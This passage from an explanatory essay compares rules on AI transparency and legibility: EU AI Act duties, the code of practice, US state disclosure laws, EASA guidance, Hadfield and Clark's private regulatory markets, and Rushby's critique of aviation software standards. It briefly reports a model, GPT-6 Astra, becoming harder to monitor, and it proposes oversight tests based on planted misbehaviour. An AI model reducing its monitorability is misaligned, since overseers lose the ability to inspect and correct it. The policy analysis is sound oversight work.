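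The Act requires logs for traceability, but not in the sense used for aircraft software. A log can show that a system rejected an applicant at 10:42 and which data it used. It doesn't link the decision to a requirement or show how the system reached it. The Act also requires output to be interpretable, but a company could probably meet that duty by explaining the output after the fact.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

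A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. TNW reports that, under the code, developers evaluate monitorability and report the results to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The code mentions transparency into chains of thought as one emerging safety measure but sets no minimum for it. A developer whose model became harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra did, would have to account for this in its report but could still release the model. The Commission could then act on the report, since it can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model.

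American state laws focus on what developers disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires a developer to promise readable reasoning, but a developer that made this promise in its published framework would have to keep it in California until it changed the framework and published a justification.

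Aviation authorities are still working out how to handle machine learning. A company could trace the short program that runs a neural network and cover every branch with a few tests, yet learn almost nothing about what the weights do. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, therefore published guidance in 2024 that adds checks on the training data and the learning process. EASA also asks for explanations suited to pilots during a flight and to engineers or investigators afterwards. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI.

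| Rule | Applies | Requires a legible design? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, but an explanation added later may be enough |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | No |
| EU code of practice | To developers that sign it | No, only a report |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No |
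| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | No |
| US credit law | Already in force | No, only reasons for a refusal |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | As guidance | Partly, through explanations for users and investigators |

The EU's new product liability rules don't prescribe a design either, although they may make an opaque one more expensive to defend in court. Developers of the leading chatbots and coding agents therefore still decide for themselves whether to keep reasoning readable.

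### Letting private regulators compete

Governments may be slow to demand legibility because they don't know how to specify it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls this a technical deficit. Leaving the details to industry creates a democratic deficit, because companies then make choices about acceptable risk that voters should be able to influence.

Under their proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. Suppose a government required that overseers catch 95% of planted misbehaviour in realistic tests. One private regulator might rely on chains of thought, and another on tools that read activations. Developers could choose either, so the rule would still work if someone found a better method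 than readable reasoning.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Auditors in Gujarat passed far too many polluting factories when the factories chose and paid them. Hadfield and Clark want governments to audit the private regulators as well as license them. That would help, but it would require some of the technical knowledge that governments lack. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that their approach would suit every case.

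### Frozen technology and paperwork

Critics of mandates worry that a rule will outlast the technology it describes. Aircraft developers worked under DO-178B for 19 years before it was replaced. A rule protecting chains of thought could likewise hinder better methods.

Allowing alternatives is hard because a rule may serve purposes that nobody wrote down. Rushby points out that MC/DC appears to be about thorough testing, but it also forces engineers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that should never run. A new method could test as thoroughly but lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing, so Rushby wants standards to state the purpose of each objective.

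Mandates can also produce documents without improving safety. In an earlier talk, *Scientific Certification*, Rushby observed that standards like DO-178B offer no evidence connecting the prescribed process to the safety goal. Officials who knew little about software tended to interpret the Ada mandate narrowly, so some projects passed over good tools for building screens and menus just because they weren't written in Ada. An AI company could similarly keep six months of perfect logs that nobody can learn anything from.

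A legibility rule could avoid some of this by testing whether the records are useful. A regulator might plant a known fault in an AI agent, give outside investigators the records the developer normally keeps, and see whether they can find the cause within a week. The developer could use any design, but it would fail if the investigators couldn't explain what had happened, even if its logs were complete.
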